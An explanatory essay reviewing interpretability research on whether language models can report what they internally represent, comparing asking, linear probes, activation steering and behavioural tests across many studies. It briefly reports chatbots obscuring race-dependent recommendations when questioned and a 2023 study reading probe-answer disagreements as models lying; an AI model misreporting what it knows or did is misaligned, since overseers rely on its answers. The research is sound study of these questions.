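# How much of what a language model represents can be reached by asking it

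## What it means for a model to represent something, and four ways to find out

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until its predictions are good. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer people. The weights store a great deal of information about the world. During a conversation, the model also computes information about that conversation, such as its language or the likely age of the person writing. Asking the model brings out some of this information. Researchers can look for the rest by reading the model's internal numbers, by changing them, or by watching what the model does, and their findings often disagree with the model's answers. This disagreement matters for safety because asking a model what information it has or what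 it has done is the easiest way to supervise it.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested models including Gemma 2 9B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, with simulated users. These users introduced themselves (as "an asian woman", for example) and then chatted with the model for six rounds about neutral topics such as bread and watching movies. The researchers then asked, as the user, "What is my race?" Gemma seldom answered correctly for users who had introduced themselves as Asian. When models in the study named no group, they mostly replied that they had no access to personal data unless the user had shared it, even though the user had done so. Yet when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their culture, Gemma sometimes chose the Lunar New Year. The fact was somewhere in the system and influenced some of the stories,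 but the direct question seldom elicited it.

### From text to activations and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a list of numbers. Each layer of the model reads these lists and adds to the numbers in them. The running list at each position in the text is called the residual stream. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older chat model from Meta, each list is 5,120 numbers long.

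If h stands for the list at one position, each layer computes an update from h and from the lists at earlier positions, and adds it:

h(next layer) = h + update

Part of the update comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to this one. The rest comes from a block of artificial neurons that transforms what is already there. Because of the copying, the list at the last word of a conversation can carry information about the whole conversation, and researchers often take their readings there. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation, or hidden state. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a single multiplication can turn it into the model's next-token prediction. If Gemma represents "this user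 is Asian" at any point during the conversation, it does so in the layers between.

The multiplication uses a fixed matrix (the unembedding matrix) and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. If there were only three candidate tokens, scoring 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program then either draws one token according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text, and builds the rest of the answer by repeating the whole computation for each new token.

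Choosing a single token discards much of the information in the model's output probabilities. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40 percent and a wrong one has 45 percent. A program that always picks the most likely token will give the wrong answer every time, and nobody reading that answer could tell that the right one was almost as likely.

### Five things "the model knows X" can mean

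People say that a model knows something in at least five senses:

- **Stored**: the weights encode X, whether or not the present text calls it up.
- **Active**: the current activations carry X.
- **Used**: X makes a difference to the output, so that different content in its place would have led to a different output.
- **Reportable**: the model can put X into words when a question calls for it.
- **Reported**: the model has actually said X.

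Almost everything stored in a model's weights is inactive at any given moment. Facts about rock bands are still stored there while the model writes a soup recipe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives a less trivial example, in which a model may be able to state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but still fail when asked which famous band first played there. From the outside, this failure looks exactly like ignorance. One plausible reading is that the fact is stored in the weights but the reversed question does not activate it.

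Letter counting shows how a representation can be active without being used. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave small open models prompts to complete with the number of times a letter occurs in a word. A classifier could read the right number from the activations, but components in the last layers lowered that number's probability, and the models gave a wrong one. The correct count was not used in the sense that matters here, because it did not guide the answer, although suppressing it could be called a kind of use.

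It is harder to show that a model uses a representation it can't report, because a model that fails to say something might only be declining to. *Verbalizable Representations* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish. Using a method called the J-lens, they located the small part of its activations that disposes it to say "Spanish" and overwrote it with the counterpart for French. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. So whatever guided the continuation was intact and correct, but the model could not draw on it to report the language. The intervention created this state artificially, and without it the model names the language easily.

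Information may be reportable but unreported only because nobody asked the model for it. Gemma may also fit this category, since it could usually name a user's race if the question came straight after the introduction. Neplenbroek and colleagues suspected beforehand that safety training would make models refuse such questions. A model can give the same response whether it is unable or unwilling to answer.

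Information does not always pass through these senses in order. The simulated user's race was never in Gemma's weights; it came from the conversation and was active from the start. Information can also be reportable without being used. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents that had to find their way between walls, and examines three cases where an agent chose a direction that a wall blocked. Each time, the model correctly said that the way was blocked when it was asked separately about the same situation.

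*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a pragmatic test from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity represents something if an observer can reliably decode that thing from it and if intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. In the terms above, a representation has to be active and capable of being used. The test doesn't require the model to be able to report what it represents, so it makes sense to ask how much of it the model can report.

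### Four ways to find out

**Asking**, or verbal elicitation, requires only the ability to send text, so it works on models whose weights a company has not released, and it returns words that anyone can read. The answer depends on the wording of the question as well as on what the model represents. A different wording may succeed where one failed, so a failed answer does not show that X is absent. The answer also comes from a new run of the model, with the question now part of the text. As *The belief-action gap in language model agents* points out, this run may recover information that the original decision never drew on, so a correct answer does not show that the model was using X a moment earlier. The model may also make up its answer. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that chatbots' recommendations changed with the user's race, but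 that their replies obscured this when they were asked about it.

**Probing** needs access to the activations and a set of labelled examples. A probe is a small classifier, and the usual kind is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which measures how far the activation points in the direction w. The sigmoid converts the total, w·h + b, into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. To train a probe for the user's age, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, added the words "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, recorded the activation at the last token, and adjusted w and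 b until p was high for one age group and low for the others. Neplenbroek and colleagues reused the same sentence for newer models.

A probe returns a prediction about X, and the typical mistake is to treat it as a fact about what the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into simpler features and ranks them twice, by how much weight the probe gives them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features the probe relied on were not the ones driving the answer. A probe may also have learned the wrong property. One trained to detect truth may instead detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples.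 *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this worry at length but grants that a successful probe shows some correlation. It is also unclear whether a probe's score can be compared with a model's stated answer at all.

**Steering** changes the activations and watches what follows:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a direction that represents some content, and α sets how far to push the activation along it. This direction can be the weights w of a probe or the difference between average activations on two kinds of text. Researchers can also remove a direction from an activation h. If v has length 1, h − (v·h)v is h without its component along v. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, removal tests whether the output depends on the information. Copying the relevant part of an activation from one run into another tests whether that part is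 enough to produce the behaviour.

Steering needs the most access, because the experimenter must be able to change the model's internals as well as read them, but it gives causal evidence. Chen and colleagues asked a chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it offered both direct and connecting flights. When they set its internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status and left the text of the conversation unchanged, it said that no direct flights were available.

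But successful steering only shows how the model behaves when steered. The model may not otherwise use that direction, and a large α can push the activations into a state that no ordinary text would produce. When Neplenbroek and colleagues increased α, Gemma's stories mentioned the user's group more and more until they broke down into nothing but those mentions. Values of α also aren't comparable across models. They used 1 for a Llama model and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about a hundred times smaller. Chen and colleagues also found that the directions that read an attribute best were not the ones that steered it best, which is evidence against treating a single vector as the model's concept of age.

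**Observing behaviour** means giving the model a task it can do well only if it has X, preferably alongside a matched task for which X is irrelevant, and recording its successes and failures. If a model continues a passage and breaks each line at the right column, it must be tracking length somehow. But different internal quantities can produce the same line breaks, and behaviour alone does not show which one the model uses. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) had to examine a model's internals to find that it estimated the characters remaining by combining its position in the line with the line's width. Scoring can also miss evidence that the model has X. Neplenbroek and colleagues searched answers for keywords that named the user's group, which missed the Lunar New Year story, Llama's replies in Spanish to users who had said they were Hispanic, and its "budget-friendly" suggestions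 to users on low incomes.

Measuring token probabilities falls somewhere between asking a model and observing it. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell which of two answers better suits a question. The answers differ only in stress, such as "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" in reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" One test checks whether the model assigns the better answer a higher probability as a continuation. The other shows the model both answers, labelled A and B, and asks which is better, then repeats the question with the labels swapped in case the model simply favours A. The probabilities also reflect what a model tends to write, and models rarely put words in capitals unprompted, so a low probability may have little to do with grammar.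 Pasternak suggests that the two tests measure separate abilities, loosely like speaking and understanding. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also warn against treating a model's answers about grammar as a direct measure of its grammatical knowledge.

### A share of what?

The question "How much can asking reach?" seems to call for a percentage, but that percentage could have several denominators, and they can't be converted into one another.

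One can count the facts a model knows, but the count depends on how many right answers knowing a fact requires. If a test asks four questions about each of ten facts and a model answers three of the four correctly for every fact, it gets 75 percent of the questions right. It knows all ten facts if one right answer is enough, but none if all four are required. Calderon and colleagues deliberately use both rules. They count a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in at least one of two settings that resemble its source text, and as known only if the model handles all four of their questions about it. This is sensible, but the resulting share covers only facts from Wikipedia that their own encoding test detected.

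Another denominator counts a fact separately for each task. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) test the same facts by open question, multiple choice, true-or-false verification and other formats, and argue that a model's weights partly encode a fact separately for each format. If they are right, a model can have "the capital of France" for one format and lack it for another, and the share of what it represents that can be reached by asking depends on which formats the experimenter includes.

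With probes, the denominator is a set of labels that researchers chose in advance. Neplenbroek and colleagues chose four attributes of the user, so the count leaves out anything else Gemma computed about these people. The labels may also divide up the model's contents incorrectly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports that, in hindsight, its probes were trained for quantities other than the ones the model represented cleanly.

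Another measure, which needs no list of features, is the fraction of the variance in activations across texts that lies along directions the model can put into words. But this measure can give very different weights to features that the model has learned equally well and uses in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to sort inputs by two features, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned both perfectly and used each for the same kind of decision, yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent. If a network like this could report only the hard feature, it would score about 5 percent by variance and 50 percent by number of features.

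## What a comparison between a probe and a question measures

Most of the evidence that models represent more than they report comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers choose a property, label examples of it, and train a probe to predict the labels from a model's activations. Then they ask the model about the same property and compare the two scores on new examples. If the probe does better, the difference is the probe-question gap. Researchers have found such gaps for many properties, including stored facts (*Inside-Out*, 2025). Treating these gaps as the amount of knowledge that asking misses requires several assumptions, and experiments have cast doubt on most of them.

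### One experiment, step by step

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can use tools such as search engines and booking systems. Before it picks a tool, a model has to work out what kind of help a request needs. The paper splits this into three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information (Source), whether it needs calculation or comparison (Transformation), and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does (World Effect). A request to look up this month's utility bills and pay the largest one has all three properties. "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" has none. The properties combine into eight classes, so random guessing gets all three right for 12.5 percent of requests.

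They collected 1,600 labelled requests for training, 200 per class, and ran each through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained a separate linear probe for each property at each of the model's 32 layers, and used another 160 requests to pick the best layer for each property (layers 14, 7 and 16). The chosen probes got all three properties right on 94.02 percent of 920 new requests.

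The researchers asked the model to write the labels for each request, giving it the definitions of the three properties and four worked examples. The model got all three labels right on 68.04 percent of the same 920 requests. The gap is therefore 26 percentage points.

Two totals don't show how far the successes overlap. But Choo and colleagues also counted the requests on which only the probes were right (29.6 percent) and those on which only the model's answer was right (3.6 percent). The other cells follow by subtraction:

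| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes right | 64.4% | 29.6% | 94.0% |
| Probes wrong | 3.6% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| Total | 68.0% | 32.0% | 100% |

On 64.4 percent of requests, both the probe and the model's own answer were right. The probe was right on 94.0 percent, so asking reached about 69 percent of the answers that the probe could read (64.4 / 94.0).

This percentage adds little to the model's overall accuracy. If the model's successes were unrelated to the probe's, the model would be right on 68 percent of requests in both rows. It was actually right on 69 percent when the probe was right and 60 percent (3.6 out of 6.0) when the probe was wrong. Those figures are not far from 68, and the 60 percent rests on only 55 requests. With a probe this accurate, the 69 percent figure had to fall between 66 and 72, whatever the relation between probe and answer.

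The probes' lead over the answers also varies by property, from 18.5 points on Source and 8.5 on Transformation to only 1.2 on World Effect. World Effect came with an explicit rule to go by the verb, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user will probably book one. The Source labels are harder to guess from a definition. Setting an alarm counts as needing no outside information, while buying a plane ticket counts as needing it. Part of the gap may come from the model not knowing the labellers' conventions, which the probes could learn from 1,600 examples.

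### What the probe can learn from the labels alone

Choo and colleagues also trained text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, without access to Llama. A classifier that only counts words and pairs of words got 83.3 percent of the test requests fully right. One that also uses short strings of letters got 86.0 percent, and one built on a separate sentence-encoding model got 84.1 percent. All three scored at least 15 points higher than Llama's own answers. Counting words and training on labels can therefore make up most of the 26-point gap, and that improvement is not evidence that Llama represents something it can't report.

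The data may explain why these classifiers did so well. Half of the training requests came largely from existing benchmarks, and some classes in that half came from a single benchmark. The self-contained calculations, for example, came from a set of school maths problems, so a classifier could identify many of them by their style.

The researchers therefore built a set of 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", says that it lists 44 cables, and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. On this set the text classifiers fell to between 36 and 39 percent and the Llama probes to 60 percent. This is decent evidence that the activations contain information that word counts don't capture. But the researchers compared probes with stated answers only on the ordinary test set, so they didn't measure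 the gap between the two on the misleading requests, where the probes' advantage over the text classifiers is most convincing.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check in 2019, the control task. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied it to 25 models. They trained probes to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". Then they gave every distinct word a class at random, kept that class fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained identical probes on the random classes. No model can have learned these classes, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word goes with which class. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

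selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

In early layers, the base-form probes were 80 to 100 percent accurate, but their selectivity was close to zero. Probes for grammatical form (past tense, plural and so on) were about as accurate and had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. The early activations must identify the word, since both the real and the random task require that. But the base-form result doesn't show that the model itself groups "walk" with "walked", because the probe could have memorized the grouping.

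Another control applies probes to a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches, with the coordinates of lines and circles but no mention of how they relate. Probes then classified the relation between two shapes as one of eight options, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each option equal weight. Probes scored 0.68 to 0.72 on the trained models and 0.48 to 0.55 on the copies with random weights.

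The researchers also probed for whether a sketch as a whole has too few, enough or too many constraints. The trained models scored 0.72 to 0.74 and the random ones 0.68 to 0.69. Without the random networks for comparison, a score of 0.72 could be mistaken for a finding about the trained model.

### Readable by which reader?

An untrained network contains the answer because the answer was already in the text. In Claude Shannon's standard mathematical sense of information, processing a text can't add information about what the text describes, though it can make that information easier or harder to extract.

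Xu and colleagues made this precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They start from a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach when it predicts the property Y blind, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach when it sees the activation X. Then:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

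For a yes-or-no property with even odds, the blind loss is 1 bit. If the best linear probe reduces the loss to 0.3 bits, the activation holds 0.7 bits of usable information for linear probes. A different family of predictors can give a different number for the same activation.

A linear classifier given only the raw coordinates of the sketches scored 0.37 on the relation between two shapes. A more flexible classifier (gradient-boosted trees) scored 0.70 on the same coordinates, about the same as a linear probe on a trained model's activations. So the trained model had put the information into a form that a linear probe could use.

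When a model answers a question in words, its later layers and the matrix that scores the next token have to extract the relevant property from its internal representations. Training shaped those parts to continue text of every kind. A probe-question gap is therefore the difference in performance between a probe fitted to one property and parts of the model that were not fitted specifically to it.

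### Information the model does not use

If the model never uses the information a probe detects, a wrong answer doesn't leave out anything that was influencing the model. Elazar and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2021, called amnesic probing. They remove the directions a probe uses to detect a property from the activations until linear probes can no longer detect it, then check whether the model's predictions get worse.

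Choo and colleagues didn't change any activations, and they acknowledge that their results don't show whether models use the probed information when they choose a tool. Liang and colleagues steered activations from "no constraint" towards "parallel", and the model's choice switched to "parallel" in at most 7 percent of cases, about as often as when they steered in random directions. This leaves the claim that the models use the relation unsupported, but it doesn't prove that they ignore it, since they may encode it along many directions that depend on context.

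Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, went further and probed for the answer as well as the knowledge. They used 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. One variant asks for the number of licence plates with two different letters but adds that the letters must be the same, and Llama 3.1 8B still calculated a number.

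The researchers recorded activations while seven models wrote out their solutions, and trained two probes on them. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is unsolvable, and the verbalization probe predicts whether the model's response treats it as unsolvable. On the licence plates, the knowledge probe predicted "unsolvable" and the verbalization probe predicted "solved". The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65 across the models, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

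They then added to the prompt that the problem was very likely unsolvable. Their figures, added together, show that the verbalization probe's output flipped in 39 to 64 percent of cases and the knowledge probe's in 15 to 30 percent. They conclude that the hint mostly changes a model's statements about solvability and leaves its knowledge largely unchanged.

This design is better than measuring only the gap between a probe and the model's answers, because it also looks inside the model for a representation of what it will say. But calling the first probe a "knowledge" probe overstates what it reads. Its labels are facts about the problems, and adding a hint doesn't change those facts, so if the probe read only them, its reading shouldn't flip in up to 30 percent of cases. The two models with the weakest knowledge probes also had the lowest cosines, and a noisy probe will have a low cosine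 with any other probe, whatever the model represents. Steering along these directions made two of Alibaba's Qwen models decline more of the unsolvable problems. In Llama and Gemma, it changed the probes' readings but not the answers.

### Labels for one side only

The probes in Choo and colleagues' experiment learned from 200 examples of each of eight classes. The model got four examples in total, so it had none for at least four of the classes. This imbalance is common, and researchers noticed early that it matters.

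In 2023 some researchers took disagreements between a probe and a model's answers as a sign that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how confident the probe and the model each were when they disagreed, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now very old models. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure. In other cases the probe did better on some questions and the model did better on others. Only confident disagreements in which the probe was right are consistent with a model having the answer but stating another, and these were rare on two of the three question sets.

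They traced much of the probes' advantage to calibration. When a well-calibrated predictor gives answers 70 percent confidence, 70 percent of them are right. The probes were close to well calibrated, while the models' own probabilities were poorly calibrated on two of the sets. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the model's answers contained information that the probe had missed.

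The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where confident disagreements were common. The models' answers there were right only 50 to 51 percent of the time, so the apparent deception turned up mainly where asking worked about as well as guessing. The researchers had used one wording per experiment and thought that better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL itself on the labeled questions. Its answers then scored higher than the probe on the original model for two question sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points, and 1.7 points lower for the third.

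The clearest recent version of this test uses engineering sketches. Liang and colleagues had each model complete a line naming two shapes, and took as its answer whichever of eight options began with the most probable token. The models scored 0.03 to 0.34, against 0.68 to 0.73 for probes on the same pairs. Mistral 7B, which scored lowest, chose "coincident" 99.8 percent of the time. Always choosing "coincident" would earn an F1 of 0.22 on that option and 0 on the other seven, and the average, 0.028, matches Mistral's score. That score reflects the model's preference for one label and doesn't measure what it represents about geometry.

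The researchers measured these habits with prompts that contained no geometry and corrected for them. This raised scores to between 0.14 and 0.38, which still left a large gap. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised the score only from 0.09 to 0.14 in the one model they tried it on. They then fine-tuned three models on 400 labelled pairs by training a small number of added weights. These models' answers scored 0.64 to 0.70, slightly higher than probes trained on the same 400 pairs, which scored 0.61 to 0.63.

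The researchers point out that fine-tuning may have changed the representations as well as how the models use them to answer, so this doesn't prove that the original models already had the relation in a usable form and just couldn't express it. But the flexible classifiers on raw coordinates reached at most 0.48 with the same 400 pairs, so fine-tuning evidently built on something already in the models.

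A model's answers can also be compared with its token probabilities, and neither method needs labels. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models assigned to the text itself, and found that the answers can underestimate a model's ability. Probabilities are also a flawed measure of that ability, since an ungrammatical sentence like "The key to the cabinets are on the table" can be more likely than a correct but unusual one.

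Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on ordinary English sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They then tested the probes on unseen examples written by linguists, in which the errors are subtler. The probes separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the models' probabilities did, and mostly kept this advantage in six other languages. This result is hard to explain by the probes learning the conventions of their test. The probabilities did better than the probes at separating grammatical sentences that describe something plausible from those that don't.

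### When asking does better

A probe can also miss things that the model states easily. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B yes-or-no questions about 570 attributes of objects in photographs. They also trained a linear probe for each attribute on 16 positive and 16 negative examples. The model's answers were right 83.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 69.6 percent for the probes.

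They also list the five attributes with the largest gaps, including "laughing", "black haired" and "pale blue". The model was right on at least 93 percent of cases for each, while none of three linear methods got above 67 percent. These are extreme cases picked from 570, but they show that a failed probe is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent an attribute. The researchers suspect that averaging caused the failures, because the probe reads the mean of the activations across the whole object, and a laughing face may account for only a few of them. The probe also reads the image before the language part of the model has processed it, so a probe at a later layer might have done better.

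Whether the probe or the model's answers scored higher depended on the property, even within one model. In naming the object from four options, the probe scored 86.8 percent and Qwen3-VL-4B's answers scored 82.3 percent. With Idefics3-8B, the probe scored 20 points higher than the answers on names but 12 points lower on attributes.

### What a fair comparison has to control

To show that a gap between a probe's results and a model's answers reflects information the model has but can't state, a study has to rule out simpler explanations. It needs to compare the probe with a classifier that sees the text but not the model, and ideally with probes trained on a random network and on random labels. It also needs to word the question in several ways, correct for the model's bias toward certain labels, and give the model as many labelled examples as the probe. An intervention should then show that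 the model uses the information the probe detects. The table shows which of these comparisons four of the studies made, with a dash for any that a study did not include.

| Study | Probe | Asking | Classifier without the model | Asking after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 86.0% | – |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, 400 labels | 0.627 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.680 |
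| Liu and colleagues, GPT2-XL, science questions | 78.8% | 76.1% | – | 6.9 points above the probe |
| de Senneville and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B, 570 attributes | 69.6% | 83.0% | – | – |

In both rows where the model was also given labels, its answers did better than the probe. But a fine-tuned model is no longer the model that people are talking to. The 68 percent measures what Llama will tell people today. How much of the other 26 points reflects what Llama represents depends on how much survives the controls, and nobody has yet run all of them on those requests. Training either the probe or the model on labels also requires someone who already knows the right answers. There may be no such person for the things an overseer would most like to learn from a model, which is why some researchers train probes without labels.

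## How many stored facts a model can recall on request

Facts are the easiest case for comparing what a model stores with what it outputs, because researchers can look up the right answers. Deciding what counts as storing a fact is harder, because one wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing from the weights.

### Ranking many answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid judging a model by a single answer. They collect many possible answers to a question, sort them into correct and incorrect, and see how well a score taken from the model ranks them. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the fraction of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

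K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building stands, and there are three correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 12 pairs. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| New York | yes | 0.10 | 0.80 |
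| NYC | yes | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Chicago | no | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Boston | no | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Los Angeles | no | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Philadelphia | no | 0.03 | 0.10 |

On the external score, "New York City" ranks above three wrong answers, "New York" above two and "NYC" above none, so K is 5/12, or 0.42. On the internal score, only one pair is in the wrong order ("NYC" below "Chicago"), so K is 11/12, or 0.92. Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

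External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The simplest is the probability that the model writes the answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability of "True". The internal score comes from a linear probe applied to the activations after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer. The researchers compare the probe with the best-performing external score.

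The researchers tested three small open models on roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If a model never gave the recorded correct answer, the researchers added it to the list of answers for that question. The probe's training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the tested facts from its training labels.

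The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40 percent, with 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B, 48 percent for Mistral 7B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5 percent.

A relative gap is the difference between the two values of K divided by the external one. In the example above it is 120 percent, although the two values differ by only 0.5. A rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would give a relative gap of 40 percent, so the 40 percent figure doesn't mean that asking misses 40 percent of the model's facts. Scores assigned at random would give a K of 0.5 on average, not 0.

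K also doesn't measure how high the scores are, which matters in one of the paper's examples. The question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The plain answer probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so accepting only answers that scored at least 0.5 would have meant rejecting all of them.

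P(True) was the best external score in every setting. These models were better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one, so asking "Is it made by Volvo Buses?" can reveal a fact that asking "Who makes it?" does not. This only helps if the questioner already has the right answer among the candidates.

The most surprising result is that the probe sometimes identified right answers that the models never gave. On 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the right answer was added, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9 percent of all questions, or about one in six of those on which sampling failed completely. On the rest of the failures, the probe ranked at least one wrong answer above the right one, so there is no comparable evidence that the model had the fact. The 9 percent falls to 7.2 percent if we count only questions on which the model also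 gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent.

Unlike P(True), the probe had labelled examples, and other comparisons between probes and questions have the same imbalance. Another worry is that the probe may be detecting how plausible an answer looks, which any language model could compute. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests a related possibility by predicting whether a model will answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On questions that only one of the models answered correctly, a model's own activations gave better predictions for factual tasks but not for mathematics. This makes it more likely that probes for factual correctness detect something specific to the model.

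Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, to save computation. They showed that models almost never produce some facts in response to that wording, but another prompt might work.

### Facts that come back in context

Calderon and colleagues think the right context would elicit some apparently hidden knowledge. They test only behaviour, so they can include models with private weights. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, they give it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, about 100 words on average, and have it complete the sentence. They also try the same passage with a direct question in place of the last sentence, because chat models don't always continue a text in the expected way. They count the fact as encoded if, out of eight attempts, more than half of the gradable answers to either prompt are right.

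In the recall test, the model answers without the passage. Two questions follow the order of the source text and two reverse it, and the model must answer each one correctly more than half the time. The researchers ran these tests on 2,150 facts and 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking, defined as any intermediate reasoning before the answer.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without thinking and 11 to 12 percent with thinking. Smaller models encoded fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that failed the encoding test fell from 85 percent in the model with 1 billion weights to 23 percent in the model with 27 billion. Failures to recall encoded facts became more common as the models grew.

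The 95 percent may include some good guesses, since a passage can narrow down the possible answers as well as help a model recall the right one. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing answers that the passage didn't give away and by turning thinking off. The recall figure could be too low, because a fact counts as recalled only if the model gets all four questions about it right. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when the questions followed the source order and 74 percent when they were reversed, so it could recall some of the facts counted as unrecalled when asked in one direction.

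Gemini 3 Pro also recalled rare facts less often. It encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6 percent from the most visited pages and 63.3 percent from the least visited. The weights therefore held most of the rare facts, although researchers used to blame such failures on a lack of room in the weights.

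Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded close to the source with more naturally worded ones in 104 statistical tests and found that the wording had no significant effect on recall. Phrasing could still matter for individual facts, with gains on some cancelling out losses on others. Recall depended much more on which part of the fact the question supplied and how much of the original context it included.

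### Why a fact may work in only one direction

Models' difficulty with reversed questions is known as the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts that put the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. The training data included 30 paraphrases of every fact, all with the description first.

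They also tested facts stated with the name first. When they supplied the description, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. This is a more thorough failure than the Volvo example, where at least one way of scoring the answers revealed the fact. Yet models could easily reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt.

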